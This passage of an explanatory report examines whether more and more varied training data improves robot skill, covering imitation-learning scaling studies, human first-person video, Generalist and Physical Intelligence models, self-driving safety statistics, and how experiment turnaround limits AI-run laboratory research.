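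Suppliers have emerged to meet this demand. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes the startup Memories.ai, which has gig workers film themselves doing physical tasks and says that three frontier AI labs are among its customers. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are recruiting large numbers of people for similar work. According to *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026), one American robot-data company wants the video-analysis firm TwelveLabs to process at least 7.3 million hours of video a year. Some of that footage will probably be useless for training.

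### Whether more data produces more skill

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) was an early controlled study of how robot performance changes with more training data. The researchers, mostly at Tsinghua University, recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times. In one experiment, they demonstrated pouring water with up to 32 different bottles, then tested the robot on eight bottles it had never seen. It earned over 80% of the available points after training with eight bottles and over 90% after training with 32.

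The variety of the demonstrations mattered far more than the number. Adding new bottles or rooms kept improving the results, roughly as a power law, while extra demonstrations with the same bottle or in the same room soon stopped helping. The researchers used this finding to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots then succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

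So with a modest amount of well-chosen data, a robot can learn a simple skill that works almost anywhere. But each of these models learned only one task, and the study doesn't show how much data a robot needs to do thousands of tasks, or to learn a new one quickly.

#### Recordings of people

In the NVIDIA-led study *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot with 22 controllable joints in each hand can learn from recordings of people. They pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video, using software to estimate wrist and finger movements. They then fine-tuned every model on the same robot demonstrations, 100 for most tasks, and tested it on five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe.

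The average completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of recordings to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. Since the robot demonstrations stayed the same, the increase is good evidence that real records of human movement produce robot skill.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted human hand movements in recordings they hadn't trained on. They fitted the error L to the amount of data D as

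L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula then gives a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. D is probably meant to be in thousands of hours, which gives a sensible error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Even then, the line reaches zero error at about 3 million hours, so progress has to slow before that point.

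The score rose by about 0.095 on average each time the hours of recordings doubled. The first such gain took 1,000 hours and the last took about 10,000, so the reported finding of "no evidence of diminishing returns" is true only on a logarithmic scale.

Recordings of people also don't remove the need for robot data. Zheng and colleagues made a small matched set in which people and a robot did similar tasks at the same kind of table, filmed from the same angles. It contained about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data. After training on both the large collection and the matched set, the robot learned to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration, with an 88% success rate. On unscrewing bottles, it reached 55%. Models that skipped either kind of training failed. (The robot also had 100 human demonstrations for the shirt and for each bottle, so it learned from more than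 one example.)

#### Half a million hours

The robotics company Generalist has published the most impressive results, though these are claims about its own products. It trained its April 2026 model, GEN-1, on more than half a million hours of data from low-cost devices that people wore while doing everyday and industrial tasks. It then trained the model on about an hour of robot data for each task it had to master.

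Generalist reports average success rates of 19% without pretraining, 64% for its earlier model GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These averages match the three tasks for which it gives separate figures:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the better evidence that data helps, because it compares the same kind of model with and without pretraining. The rise from 64% to 99% came with nearly twice as much data, but also with more compute, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model, so nobody outside Generalist can tell how much the extra data contributed.

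Three tasks are also a small sample, and Generalist says that other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%. Even 99% may not be enough in a factory. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so a robot working nonstop at 99% would fold about 300 an hour and get about three wrong.

An earlier report, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, gives more detail on scaling. Its prediction error on a new task falls as a power law in the amount of pretraining data:

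L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D_c and α are constants fitted to each task. Models with a billion weights stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than its volume, which agrees with the 2024 study. But larger models need no extra recordings, so part of the improvement that looks like the effect of data depends on having enough compute to use it.

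### New homes, objects and tasks

A household robot needs to work in homes it has never seen. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model tested on robots tidying homes that were absent from its training data. The company varied the number of training environments to see how many the model needed. With about 100, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home.

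The company also removed one kind of data at a time. The table shows how often the robot succeeded at cleaning steps and at moving unfamiliar objects into a drawer.

| Training data | Cleaning | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without earlier data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

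Removing web data barely affected how well the robot cleaned but made it worse at recognising unfamiliar objects. Removing data from other robots made it worse on every measure, even though those robots had different bodies. The model had only about 400 hours of data from the mobile robots in the test, so most of its ability to cope with new homes must have come from other sources. Each removal also reduced the total amount of data, so the table doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of volume.

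Recordings of people can also help robot models in new settings, but they seem to help only models that have already trained on data from varied robots. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that after such pretraining, adding human data nearly doubled performance in settings that appeared only in the human data. This resembles the finding that language models benefit most from narrow records once they have learned the prerequisites.

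#### Tasks nobody demonstrated

Learning a new task is harder than doing a known one in a new room. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence asked a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task the company had never demonstrated to it. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained the system's step planner on those spoken instructions, using no new recordings of movement, and the robot could do the task alone.

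After a long search, the company found two training episodes in which a robot pushed an air fryer's basket shut or moved it, along with some data from a public collection. So the training data covered a little of the task, and the robot combined pieces of other tasks to do it. In tests like these, the success rate was 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, compared with over 90% on many practised tasks.

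The same project gives clearer evidence that this ability comes from variety in the data. The researchers trained one model without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a random fifth. Both models had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on new short tasks, while the second did about as well as a model trained on the full dataset.

Physical Intelligence also had the model fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which it had no laundry data. Ten experienced operators who had folded shirts with a smaller robot tried the task with the industrial arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and the model 80%. This is close to human-level skill, but the operators were controlling the arms remotely, and people would do far better folding shirts by hand.

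#### Learning from one demonstration

Generalist's newest model learns some tasks without any change to its weights. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the company placed a single 3-to-12-second demonstration in the model's input and then had the robot do the task. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small weight updates, using five minutes of data per task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

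Those ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it nearly knows, which seems right. The result suggests that a well-prepared robot needs very little data to learn a simple task, but the preparation took more than eight months of pretraining on a huge dataset. If this holds for longer tasks, a rare job might need only a few demonstrations of its own.

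This is still a company's own test, and the tasks last seconds. In one demonstration, Generalist's robot used a dustpan to lift a block into a bowl. The company searched nearly 1.9 million scenes for similar training examples and found nothing very close. Most developers do less to check whether a task is new, but Generalist can't be sure that such a large collection contains no similar example.

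### Practice on the job

A robot that copies people has trouble becoming reliable, even with good examples. Suppose a task takes T steps, and at each step the robot has a small chance ε of slipping into a situation absent from its training data, where it does everything wrong from then on. The slip comes halfway through on average, leaving T/2 bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps is about

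εT × T/2 = εT²/2

as long as εT is small. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, that is 50 bad steps. If the robot could recover from each slip in one step, the expected number would be only εT, or 0.1. Skilled demonstrators rarely make the robot's mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them.

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes Recap, a method for supplying this missing data. A person watches the robot work and takes over when it goes wrong, which shows it how to recover. The robot also practises alone. A second model, the value function, estimates how close the robot is to finishing at each moment of the recording. Actions are labelled good or bad depending on whether they raise or lower this estimate, since an action that raises it was probably good. The robot model trains on both kinds, and when the robot is put to work, the developer prompts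 the model for good actions.

The value function helps with mistakes that only show up later. If the robot picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle, it may be unable to insert the holder several seconds afterwards. A grade for the whole attempt wouldn't identify the grip as the cause.

The company compared the same model before and after this practice. Successful completions per hour more than doubled on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso. Amin (2026) and co-authors report in the conference version that the failure rate roughly halved on some of these tasks. After the practice, the robot made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. and folded 50 different pieces of laundry in a home that was new to it.

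This is better evidence of a lasting gain than a high score on one occasion, because practice changed the model's weights. But each practised model specialised in one task. Physical Intelligence later trained π0.7, a single general model, on the recordings from this practice, and it matched the specialists' success rates. Recordings of one robot's practice can therefore help another model learn the same skill.

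#### Records from paying customers

Robots can keep learning after they are deployed. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), its partner Weave, whose robots fold laundry for customers, compared two versions of the same model after fine-tuning both. Only one had Weave's own records in its pretraining data. That version missed 42% fewer grasps and needed 50% fewer interventions from remote staff. Another partner, Ultra, found that adding its records helped robots pack orders faster.

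Such comparisons come close to testing the claim about real-world data. But both partners have a commercial interest in the results, and Weave doesn't report giving the other version an equal amount of different data. It also measured the benefit on its own robots, doing the job that produced the records. The gains show that data from real work can improve a model at that work, but not that it gives the model a more general skill.

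### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's editorial estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. That is plausible, since someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would read about 16 trillion tokens in that time. In August 2025, the largest collection of data from remotely operated robots held about one year of data. If it grew by one year of data each year, it would take about 100,000 years to catch up.

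Three months later, Generalist titled a section of its GEN-0 report "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would need almost 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total of 100,000 years. NVIDIA's million hours come to 114 years. Collections are growing quickly, though. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the training datasets of language models have doubled about every six months. A million-hour collection that doubled at that pace would pass Goldberg's total in about five years.

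These totals count different things. Goldberg counted video combined with a robot's motion commands, which recordings of people don't contain. The experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that human data can substitute for much of the robot data if a developer adds a little robot data, but nobody has measured how many hours of human data are as useful as one hour of robot data.

A more basic problem is that the estimate describes how much data language models used, not how much robots need. A language model had to learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which a robot that tidies kitchens doesn't need. π0.5 came close to its best performance in a new home after training in about 100 environments. Even so, half a million hours is already over five times the waking life of a sixteen-year-old, who is much better with their hands than any of these robots. More data alone may therefore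 be an inefficient way to close the gap in skill.

In a January interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg repeated his concern and said the shortage was worst for dexterous handling. Other companies agree. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the founders of Dexory, which makes a 60-foot warehouse robot, as saying that physical AI is "a thousand percent" behind digital AI because of its data. Robot makers that collect data have some interest in saying it is scarce, just as Generalist has some interest in saying it has enough.

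Goldberg's solution is to get useful robots working sooner. He would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make robots reliable enough for paying customers. The robots would then collect data as they worked and learn related skills. Ambi's robots collected 22 years of data this way in four years, while sorting over 100 million packages, and went from sorting to the quite different job of stacking. But their data covers far fewer kinds of movement than the recordings of people in homes and factories, and the scaling studies found variety most valuable.

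### Driving

Self-driving cars have followed Goldberg's plan for longer than other robots. A car can record camera images, steering, braking and what happened next on every trip, and much driving is similar enough that data from one mile helps with others. According to Goldberg, Waymo uses data from its working taxis to improve them and to add related skills, such as merging on highways.

Simulation is also more useful for cars than for robot hands. A car that is driven well touches only the road, so a small error in the modelled friction rarely ruins a manoeuvre. Developers can replay a recorded junction with a cyclist appearing a second earlier, or practise thousands of times an emergency that the fleet met once. Other people are harder to simulate, because the cyclist's reaction depends on what the car does. Cursor has the same difficulty, because programmers are harder to simulate than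 their computers.

Waymo passed 100 million miles without a driver in July 2025, and reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same cities. This is strong evidence that a machine can exceed ordinary human skill at a physical job, but weaker evidence that driving data alone achieved this. Goldberg notes that Waymo combines learning with conventional engineering, and that people guide the cars remotely when something unfamiliar happens.

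Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a self-driving fleet is safer than human drivers. American drivers have about r = 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving m hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−rm). That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/r = 2.5, or 250 million miles. If the fleet does have deaths, but at a rate 20% lower than people's, it takes more than 10 billion miles to show this with reasonable confidence. Miles driven before a software change also may not count as evidence about the new version.

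The rarity of some events limits learning as well as measurement. Even a very large fleet will record only a handful of examples of an event that occurs once in 100 million miles, so the driving system has to learn to handle such events from simulation or near misses, or rely on general skill at avoiding obstacles.

Waymo still opens one city at a time, mapping the streets and testing there before it carries passengers. A new city can bring different junctions, weather and local habits, but the time before launch also depends on local rules and how much caution is needed, so it doesn't measure how much the model has to learn. A company could measure that by running its existing model in a new city, with a safety driver and no local training, and counting how often the driver took over. If the rate were close to that in older cities, most of the skill would have transferred. The number of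 local miles needed to remove the remaining difference would show how much new data the city required.

### Experiments chosen by a model

A laboratory can give a model facts that nobody has recorded. The model proposes a set of experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the model uses the measurements to choose the next set. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in this way. They reported that this setup reduced the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%.

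Making one protein more cheaply doesn't make GPT-5 better at chemistry, because the model's weights stay the same unless the developer trains it on the measurements. The laboratory can keep the recipe and notes, which may help with similar proteins.

The loop may work without much skill from the language model. Standard statistical methods can also search for a good mixture by fitting a curve to past measurements and testing the mixtures that the curve predicts will do well. Running such a method with the same equipment and number of experiments would show what the language model adds.

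A developer could test for a lasting gain in skill by training one copy of a model on the records of many finished projects and leaving another copy unchanged. Both would then get new problems, with no access to the records and the same budget for experiments. If the trained copy reached a good result in 10 rounds where the other took 20, it would have learned something general about choosing experiments, unless it was faster only on close relatives of the old problems. In that case, it would have learned facts about their chemistry.

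#### How experiment time limits learning

If designing an experiment takes time d and getting its result takes time e, the model can complete at most 1/(d + e) rounds per unit of time. When d is an hour and e is a week, the limit is 51.8 rounds a year. A model that designs experiments 100 times faster has a limit of only 52.1.

In EdgeBench, a GPT-5.5 agent submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours. The table shows how long 224 rounds would take with slower feedback, not counting the time spent on design.

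| Time to get a result | Rounds per year | Time for 224 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 525,600 | 3.7 hours |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 9.3 days |
| 1 day | 365 | 7.4 months |
| 1 week | 52 | 4.3 years |
| 3 months | 4 | 56 years |

Many software tests take a minute or less, while growing cells commonly takes days and growing a crop takes months. A model that learns by trial and error could need decades of farming to make as many attempts as it can in an afternoon of programming.

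Running experiments in parallel saves time, but the speedup is smaller than the number of experiments run at once. Suppose a model is searching for the highest dose of a chemical that cells survive, among a million possible doses. If it tests one dose per round, it can halve the range each time and needs 20 rounds. If it tests 99 doses per round, it can divide the range into 100 parts each time and needs only three rounds, because 100³ is a million. It finishes almost seven times faster but uses 297 tests instead of 20. Testing 999 doses per round would save only one more round.

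Parallel tests are most useful when the model already knows which quantities to vary, as in a search for a cheaper mixture, and least useful when it must understand a surprising result before it can plan the next experiment. Faster measurements would help in both cases. For example, a laboratory could use a one-day test to predict the result of a three-month test, though such early signs can mislead a model here too.

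Training a lasting skill takes much longer than solving one problem, because the model needs experience of many problems. If a project takes 20 weekly rounds, a laboratory running projects one after another can finish 2.6 a year. To collect 1,000 projects in a year, a developer would need nearly 400 laboratories, or equipment that could run nearly 400 projects at once. Past research could supply some of this experience more cheaply if developers could get the original records, including those of failed experiments, from the laboratories that kept them.
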